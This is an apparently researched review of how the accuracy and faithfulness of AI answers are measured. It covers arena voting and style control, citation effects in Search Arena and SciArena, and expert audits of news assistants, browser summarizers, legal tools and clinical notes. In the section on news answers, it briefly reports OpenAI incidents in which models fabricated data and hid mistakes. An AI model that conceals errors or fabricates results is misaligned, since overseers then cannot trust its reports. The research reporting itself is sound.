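| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because the features occur together. An answer with many headers usually has bold text and lists too, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone includes the effects of the others. The effects of bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the analysis, but they raise the probability of winning an even match only to about 53 and 54 percent, respectively.

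Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a sliding window of 50 words, averaged over the answer. It is nearly unrelated to length, but it is hard to classify as presentation because an answer that makes more distinct points will probably use more distinct words. The researchers removed capitalized words as a rough way to exclude names, and the association was still 13.3 percent. They accept that it may reflect specific content.

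The researchers also split the votes by task. For summarization, the task closest to answering from a supplied document, bold text was associated with 34.7 percent higher odds of winning, or a 57 percent chance in an otherwise even match. This estimate is only suggestive because it comes from 2,943 votes and the researchers identified summarization requests with simple keyword rules. It is consistent with people skimming summaries, but bold text may also help readers find the main points, which is a fair reason to prefer a summary.

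In the formatting analysis, the association with bold text was much weaker in conversations with more than one turn (7.4 percent) than when people voted after a single exchange (30.1 percent). People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more patiently.

Some of these margins are probably too narrow because the data have no user identifiers. The analysis therefore has to treat every vote as independent, even if one visitor cast fifty of them or a whole class voted on the same exercise.

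### What the adjustment may remove

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live site, which uses its own version of style control, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first when Zilinskas and colleagues turned style control on in July 2026.

Adjusting for length and formatting can penalize models for giving better answers, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. Suppose that visitors compared the two ticket answers and preferred A because it mentions the fee, which also makes it longer. If models that include such details usually write longer answers, the regression will attribute some of the preference for those answers to length, and the models will fall in the adjusted ranking for being more complete. The same could happen with headers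 that make a long answer easier to use. On Compar:IA, the models with higher unadjusted ratings did format more (a correlation of 0.60). This is consistent with formatting winning votes by itself, and also with better models organizing their answers better.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared both kinds of ranking with tests of ability that involve no votes. The unadjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 for the formatting-adjusted ranking and 0.635 for the fully adjusted one. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests they used, though never by a statistically clear amount. The seven results are also not independent, since many of the same models appear in several tests. Still, they don't suggest that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to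 ability. The tests mostly cover knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they can't show which ranking better reflects faithfulness.

The researchers advise sites to publish both rankings and say what the adjustment removes. Readers can then see that a model's position depends heavily on presentation, without being told that this is a bias. Their advice seems right, and it is more cautious than Compar:IA's practice of showing the adjusted ranking by default. They also recommend that sites randomly vary the formatting of identical answers, which would settle much of the question.

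### How much accuracy matters

Visitors also tend to vote for accurate answers. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, score every answer in their Arena data from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. They then estimated how accuracy and style each related to the votes, holding the other fixed. Accuracy mattered most. An answer that scored 7 would beat an otherwise similar answer that scored 3 about 73 percent of the time.

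Near the top of the scale, accuracy made less difference. A 10 would beat a 7 an estimated 57 percent of the time and a 9 only 53 percent. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, or roughly three times as long judging by the spread of lengths, would win 60 percent of the time. So users usually reject an answer that is badly wrong, but one with a single invented detail could easily win if it is much longer. The estimates also imply that 16 percent of users gave accuracy no weight, although that figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers.

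The scores are an imperfect measure of what voters noticed. The judge had the request and the answer but no separate source, so it scored factuality, not faithfulness. It may also have marked down answers that merely looked poor, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did. When Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, the two judges put an estimated 81 percent of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) but often disagreed about the middle scores.

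### Citations in Search Arena

Voters on Search Arena, the section of the Arena site for models that search the web, can check answers by clicking the citations in them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) released about 24,000 conversations from seven weeks in the spring of 2025, about 12,000 of them with votes. The users came from 136 countries. They asked about topics ranging from laptops to market trends, and only a fifth of the requests were for a simple fact.

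Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, which corresponds to raising the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50 to about 55 percent. Longer answers also tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.334, but the length coefficient was less than half as large when people wanted a simple fact.

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether citations had to support the claims they accompanied to win votes. They took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each kind of request, and downloaded the cited pages. They used a language model to split each answer into claims and classify each citation as supporting its claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley–Terry regression.

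Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so both were almost equally associated with winning. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may be swayed by the mere presence of a citation.

That is a reasonable reading, but there are others. Some "irrelevant" citations came close to supporting their claims, such as when the page covered a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond the page. A reader who clicked on one might have been satisfied. The language model's labels must also contain some errors, especially since the team had trouble downloading pages, and every supporting citation mislabeled as irrelevant would bring the two coefficients closer together. Answers with many citations of any kind may also cover more material. The missing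 effect for contradicting citations is weak evidence that voters don't care about them, because if few answers contained any, even a strong dislike would be hard to detect.

Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's vote 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since only the person who asked knows exactly what they wanted.

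### Citations among researchers

The results look different on SciArena, a site for questions about scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *SciArena*) recruited 102 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training before voting. For each question, a search system picked 30 passages from papers and gave them to both models, which wrote plain-text answers with citations. A second expert in a similar field judged 400 of the pairs and agreed with the first 82 percent of the time.

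In a sample of 3,000 votes, Zhao and colleagues found that supporting citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.155) and irrelevant or contradicting ones with losing (−0.154). The total number of citations was only weakly associated with winning (0.039). Unlike voters on Search Arena, these voters seem to have preferred citations that supported the answer.

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, published a closer analysis of 12,249 SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

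$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but its diversity is still 2. If all eight citations go to one paper, its diversity is 0.

Hou and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers, the age of the cited papers, and how much each answer said that the other did not, as well as for differences between models, subjects and types of question. An answer with one standard deviation more diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win (95 percent interval 0.1 to 3.5), and one with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win (−5.3 to −1.8). The diversity estimate is much less certain because its interval nearly includes zero.

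With diversity held fixed, an answer often gains citations by citing the same papers again, as in the example with eight citations. Researchers may find that repetitive or cluttered, so this result doesn't show that they dislike well-sourced answers. But an answer one standard deviation higher on both measures would still come out slightly behind, so the estimates don't suggest that adding many new sources wins votes.

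Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, in which people who had or were studying for doctorates compared 169 pairs of answers. Diversity added 11.7 points and the number of citations subtracted 6.5. Answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists lost 10.1 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. But every pair came from the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the annotators preferred one model for some other reason, that model's citation habits would look like advantages. The larger SciArena analysis, with 23 models, is less prone to this problem.

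### Why the results differ

| | Search Arena | SciArena (Zhao and colleagues) | SciArena (Hou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | General public | Trained researchers | Trained researchers |
| Where the sources came from | Each system's own web search | Same 30 passages for both models | Same 30 passages for both models |
| More citations | 0.209 (about +5 points in an even match) | 0.039 (about +1 point) | −3.5 points |
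| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 | Not measured |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, counted with contradicting ones | Not measured |

The results conflict partly because the researchers controlled for different variables. The two SciArena analyses used votes from the same site, but having more citations helped an answer slightly in one and hurt it in the other. Answers with more citations usually draw on more sources, so a regression that leaves out source diversity attributes its effect to the number of citations. Search Arena's 0.209 could therefore include a preference for varied sources, and a version of Hou and colleagues' analysis on the Search Arena votes might well give a smaller or even negative figure.

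This can't easily explain the result for irrelevant citations. Zhao and colleagues and Miroyan and colleagues both added counts of good and bad citations to a Bradley–Terry regression, yet bad citations were associated with losing in the first study and irrelevant ones with winning in the second. Unlike Miroyan and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, and their labelling model compared each source with the whole answer instead of a single claim. It would be surprising if these differences alone reversed the sign.

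The obvious explanation for the opposite results is that different people voted. A doctoral student reading about their own field may recognize a paper from the author and year, and know without opening it that it has nothing to do with the sentence. Someone asking Search Arena for a laptop recommendation sees a link to a website they may never have heard of. Ordinary users also differ from one another. In Fradkin and colleagues' Arena data, links had almost no effect on average, but tastes varied more for links than for any other feature. A user one standard deviation above the average would choose an answer with a link over the same answer without one about 81 percent of the time, and a user one standard deviation below would do so about 17 percent of the time. With tastes this varied, two sites could easily get opposite averages by attracting different people.

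How the systems found their sources may matter as much. On SciArena both models had the same passages, so an extra citation reflects only how a model used them. On Search Arena each system did its own search, and a wider search could turn up both better material and more pages to cite. One Perplexity model won 63.9 percent of its comparisons when set to retrieve more from the web and 57.6 percent at the medium setting. Citations, including irrelevant ones, could therefore be a by-product of the thorough searching that improved an answer.

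Access to the sources probably explains less. Hou and colleagues note that the researchers could consult the cited papers, but Search Arena's visitors could also click on the links they were given. The two groups may have differed in how often they checked the sources, but both were able to.

These explanations are hard to separate because the sites differ in all of these ways at once. Showing the same SciArena pairs to members of the public would help. If they also preferred the answers with supporting citations, the cause would more likely be the shared passages or the scientific subject, and if they didn't, it would more likely be the researchers' expertise.

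### Votes from people who may not have opened the source

None of these analyses includes a record of whether the voter opened a source, which is the main obstacle to using votes as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose answer A had a link to the railway's notice after "within five working days". A visitor who clicked the link would find no delivery time in the notice, but one who didn't would see a specific promise with a source attached and might reasonably prefer A. The site would record the same kind of vote from both, so if most visitors don't click, A's unsupported claim would count in its favour.

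A voter who rejects an unfaithful answer may not have checked it against the supplied content either. Zhao and colleagues read 100 cases in which voters rejected both answers or preferred a weaker model's answer to a top model's. Common faults included claims that conflicted with the cited papers, but also missing detail, poor structure and failure to answer the question. An answer can have several of these faults, and the voter may have objected only to the most visible one.

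The data are also correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both stress, so the coefficient of 0.27 does not show that a developer could win votes by adding irrelevant links to a finished answer. Testing that would require changing only the citations. Hou and colleagues did this with four automated judges, by altering the reference lists of ResearchQA answers. Shuffling the words in the titles or putting in wrong years made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each reference led to the wrong paper, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, so they were reacting to how the references looked.

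A comparison site could run the same test on people by showing some visitors an answer with its original links and others the same answer with links to unrelated pages, and recording who clicked. If the answer won just as often with the wrong links, that would show the votes did not depend on whether the sources supported the claims. The click records would show whether visitors missed the problem because they never opened the links.

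## Specialist reviews of systems in use

Journalists, lawyers and doctors who review answers from real products open the sources as part of the job, whereas visitors to a comparison site can vote without opening any links. The specialists also know the subject, so they may notice that a source is ten years out of date or was meant as a joke.

### News answers checked by journalists

In February 2025, the BBC published a review of how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. It gave the assistants access to its website and asked them to use its articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then checked the answers, as Owen (2025) reported. They found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19 percent of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual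 errors, and 13 percent of the quotations credited to BBC articles were altered or not in the article.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with the BBC on a larger scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and each broadcaster added a request to use its own reporting where possible. 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to these questions without being told which assistant had written them.

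The journalists judged separately whether the facts were right, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether there was enough context for a reader who didn't know the subject. These criteria correspond roughly to factuality, faithfulness and completeness. The journalists also checked quotations, the line between opinion and fact, and any slant the assistant had added. They rated each point "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

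Overall, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31 percent), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent). The results by assistant look odd at first:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
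| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini was by far the worst on sourcing but no worse than the others on factual accuracy. This is partly because an answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true, and 42 percent of Gemini's answers had no such link. Gemini also tended to write "according to" a broadcaster and then link to another site or to nothing. The EBU suspects that asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting encouraged this. If so, ordinary users would see less of it. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45 to about 34 percent.

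A BBC reviewer found a misquotation in a Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham by checking it against the cited article. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer quoted the leader of the Unite union as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". In the article, she complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". The meaning is almost the same, so even someone who had followed the strike closely would probably not have noticed the change. The reviewer could not find two other quotations, credited to the union and the city council, in the cited articles or elsewhere.

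Figures are just as hard to judge without opening the source, because copied and invented ones look the same. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that many of the numbers in ChatGPT's description of China's exports appeared in neither of its two sources, and said its journalist could hardly tell whether they were right. Newer models can invent data too. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six incidents from training or evaluation, including fabricated data, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* (2026). OpenAI warned against treating individual cases as evidence of how often this happens.

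Reviewers sometimes need to check a source's date as well as its content. When asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The BBC's reviewer checked the date, but a reviewer who only compared the sentence with the article might well have passed it.

The EBU gave the journalists briefings and worked examples, but its account of the method includes no agreement score. Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every issue a journalist had rated significant. That should have removed many unfair criticisms, but it would seldom have caught an error the journalist had missed.

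Only the BBC took part in both rounds. Its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237, a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. The assistants had probably improved, but the questions had also changed. The organizers had to coordinate 22 broadcasters and therefore choose questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. However, the BBC had used paid or business versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

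### Summaries of an article on the screen

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (July 2026) reported much more positive results in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They tested the built-in summarizers of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, by opening 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in each browser and saving the 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and labelled each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable. On average, 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences were supported, 14.7 percent were unverifiable and 2.5 percent were contradicted.

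GPT-5.5 labelled the sentences, and people checked a sample of 880 from 90 summaries. Two annotators first labelled 269 of these independently, agreed on 87 percent (kappa 0.67) and settled their differences. One of them labelled the rest. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels 94 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for a judge that approved everything. The model agreed with the human labels more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Settling the disagreements may have removed some careless labels, and agreement would also have been higher if the annotators could see the model's labels.

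The same summaries look quite different when the unit is a whole summary:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences supported by the article, on average | 82.8% |
| Summaries in which every sentence is supported | Comet 42.1%, Edge 25.3%, Chrome 12.1% |
| Sentences with a made-up claim, in the hand-checked sample | 9 of 880 (1%) |
| Summaries with a made-up claim, in the same sample | 9 of 90 (10%) |

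Nearly three quarters of the summaries fail under the all-or-nothing rule, not far below the 81 percent of answers in which the journalists found some issue. The two studies' findings on how often something is wrong are therefore closer than their headlines suggest. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3 percent, compared with 83.4 for Comet) but fewer fully supported summaries than Comet, presumably because Comet's summaries are shorter and contain fewer sentences that could be wrong.

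The tasks also differ, because a browser summarizer is given the article, while the assistants had to find their own sources. Many of the faults the journalists caught came from that search, including a satirical radio segment treated as news, links to pages that never existed, and outdated articles. Xia and colleagues measured only whether the article supports the summary. Their articles date from January 2024 to June 2025 and the summaries from early 2026, so a summary that named Francis as the current pope would count as supported if the article also named him. The journalists marked down ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for that statement because Francis had died the month before.

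GPT-5.5's error definitions were narrower than the journalists' in some ways and broader in others. GPT-5.5 was instructed to disregard statements about who published an article and when, and its labels didn't penalize omissions, whereas the journalists looked at both sourcing and missing context. But GPT-5.5 also labeled some sentences unverifiable that a journalist would have accepted. One summary correctly described Sensex and Nifty as Indian stock indexes, although the article didn't mention India in connection with them. Of the 144 unverifiable sentences in the hand-checked sample, 19 contained accurate background like this and another 19 drew on other text on the page, such as the title of an embedded video. The most common fault was misattribution (40 sentences), often because the summarizer had merged two people's statements and credited each person with both.

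Sometimes a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors, kept the browser from opening an article, and the assistant produced a plausible summary anyway. Xia and colleagues took screenshots and discarded these summaries, 628 of them from Chrome and seven from each of the other browsers. This was right for a study of how well the tools summarize articles they can read, and ordinary users meet fewer CAPTCHAs than nine virtual machines opening thousands of pages. Still, summarizing a page that the browser could not open is a very serious failure of grounding, and the 82.8 percent figure does not include these cases.

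Xia and colleagues write that their results revise the pessimistic picture from the broadcasters' reviews. That seems right for people who open an article and ask for the gist, but the results are weak evidence about people who ask an assistant what happened today. The models in their study were also most of a year newer, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the task. Having journalists rate a few hundred of the browser summaries with the EBU's form would help separate the effect of the task from that of the newer models.

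### Legal answers with the wrong authority

Lawyers need more from a source than most readers do, because a court will want to see it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools that search a database of cases and statutes before answering. Some companies selling such tools had advertised them as avoiding or even eliminating hallucinations.

The team put just over 200 queries to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and plain GPT-4. The queries included ordinary research questions, questions about a particular jurisdiction or recent changes in the law, and some with a false premise. Legally trained reviewers labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and gave it a second label for grounding. An answer was *grounded* if valid authorities supported its main legal claims, *ungrounded*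 if those claims had no citation, and *misgrounded* if it cited an authority that did not support them.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that the cited source didn't support it. Suppose a tool says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The statement is true and the case is real, so checking only the legal conclusion and whether the case exists would miss the error. A lawyer who copied the citation into a brief would still be in trouble. If the tool had given no citation, the answer would have counted only as incomplete, because the reader could see that the research still had to be done.

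Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of queries and answered 65 percent accurately, meaning the answer was both correct and grounded. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33 percent and was accurate on 42 percent. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 percent, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete, so its low rate partly reflects how little it answered. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 percent. The reviewers agreed on the final label about 85 percent of the time (kappa 0.77), which is high for this kind of work, probably in part because the labeling scheme was explicit.

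Another kind of error took a reviewer who knew the law to catch. Lexis+ AI set out the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer was wrong because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, though someone who read only the opinion would find the test there. The error resembles the one involving the bird flu article from 2006, but nothing in a court opinion shows that a later court has overruled it.

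The combined rate is less useful than the two labels behind it. A tenant who wants to know whether she can break her lease is mainly harmed by wrong answers, while a lawyer can also be harmed by a correct answer that cites the wrong case. The queries were deliberately difficult, so 17 or 33 percent is not the rate a firm would see in a normal week. The tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed their products since.

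### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

Many doctors now use software that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note. The transcript is the source, and an error in the note can stay in the patient's record for years. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians compare 450 such notes with their transcripts.

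The clinicians checked each sentence of a note against the transcript to find invented content, and each sentence of the transcript against the note to find relevant information the note had left out. They then graded each error as *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as *minor* otherwise.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
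| Inventions | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of inventions) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

An invention was more likely than an omission to be dangerous, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. The percentages in the third column don't show this because they have different denominators. There was about one major invention for every five notes and roughly two major omissions for every three. A review that checked only the claims in the notes would have missed most of the clinically important errors.

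Some of the invented statements negated what the patient had said. Suppose a patient says she gets chest pain on the stairs, but the note records "no chest pain". That phrase is common in clinical notes, so a colleague reading it later would have no reason to doubt it. A clinician with the transcript would see the conflict at once and would know that pain on exertion may point to heart disease, which makes the error a major one.

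The totals combine 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, some of which the team tried and abandoned, so they don't give the error rate of any one product. Asgari and colleagues report that their revisions brought major errors below the rates that earlier research had found in notes written by people. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is indirect because the earlier researchers used other consultations and their own definitions of error. A better comparison would have clinicians grade human and generated notes of the same consultations without knowing which was which.

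### Grading errors by harm

The clinical figures also show how much depends on the weight given to each grade. Let $n_g$ be the number of errors of grade $g$ and $w_g$ the weight for that grade. The total is then

$$H = \sum_g w_g\, n_g$$

If every error counts the same, omissions outweigh inventions by 1,712 to 191, or about nine to one. If a major error counts ten times as much as a minor one, the totals are 4,286 and 947, or about 4.5 to one. If only major errors count, the ratio is 3.4 to one. Omissions score worse under all three weightings, but two products with closer scores could easily swap ranks depending on the weighting, and the data don't show that ten is the right weight. Publishing the number of errors at each grade is safer, and lets a hospital or newsroom apply its own weights.

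Reviewers also have to decide whether a grade measures how far a summary departs from the article or how much an error could harm the reader. Xia and colleagues ranked errors by type, with made-up claims as the most serious. Their ranking is a rough guide to departure from the article, but not to harm. One summary stated that Donald Trump had not attempted to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made few attempts. This counts as inaccurate wording, a milder type than invention, yet it could easily do more harm than a made-up date in the last paragraph.

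The EBU graded by effect, which is closer to what readers care about but leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. A BBC journalist objected to an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after 38 years. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened the investigation after he was cleared, but they had reopened it while the appeal was still under way. Most readers would see this as a slip of timing, but the journalist said it was unfair to the police force and would have led to a complaint, because it implied that they had waited. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE also objected when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", since the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". RTVE called the nuance very relevant, though other editors might have accepted the wording.

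The severity of an error can also depend on who reads it. In the ticket case, it depends on which ticket the customer holds, which the reviewer may not know. Doctors reading a full consultation can judge severity more easily because the transcript contains most of what they need to know about the patient.

### Samples, versions and reviewers with a stake

None of these samples was drawn at random from the questions people ask. The broadcasters started from popular searches but kept only the questions on which most of them had published something, which should have made it easier for the assistants to find a good source. Xia and colleagues dropped two outlets, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, whose pages the browsers consistently declined to summarize. The legal researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. Rates from samples like these are best used to compare products tested on the same questions,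 and are poor estimates of how often a user will get a bad answer.

The products also change faster than people can review them. The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025. By the time the EBU published its findings that October, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 percent figure alongside the EBU's demand for enforceable rules on AI companies. The article gave the date of the study but did not mention newer models.

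The broadcasters have an interest in finding faults, above all in sourcing, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and more prominent links to it. CBC/Radio-Canada, two of whose newsrooms took part, is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Asgari and colleagues had an interest in finding few faults, since they included people from Tortus, which makes software for writing clinical notes. The journalists didn't see the assistants' names, but Gemini's missing links may well have identified its answers.

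The reviewers' stake in the results doesn't stop anyone from checking the errors they documented. Any reader can open the BBC's article on the Birmingham strike and see that the quotation is wrong. The stake has more room to influence judgments that others can't easily repeat, such as whether an issue was significant or minor. It could therefore shift the 45 percent figure for significant issues more than the 81 percent figure for issues of any kind. Outside reviewers could test this by regrading a random sample of the answers, including ones that passed, without seeing the first verdicts.
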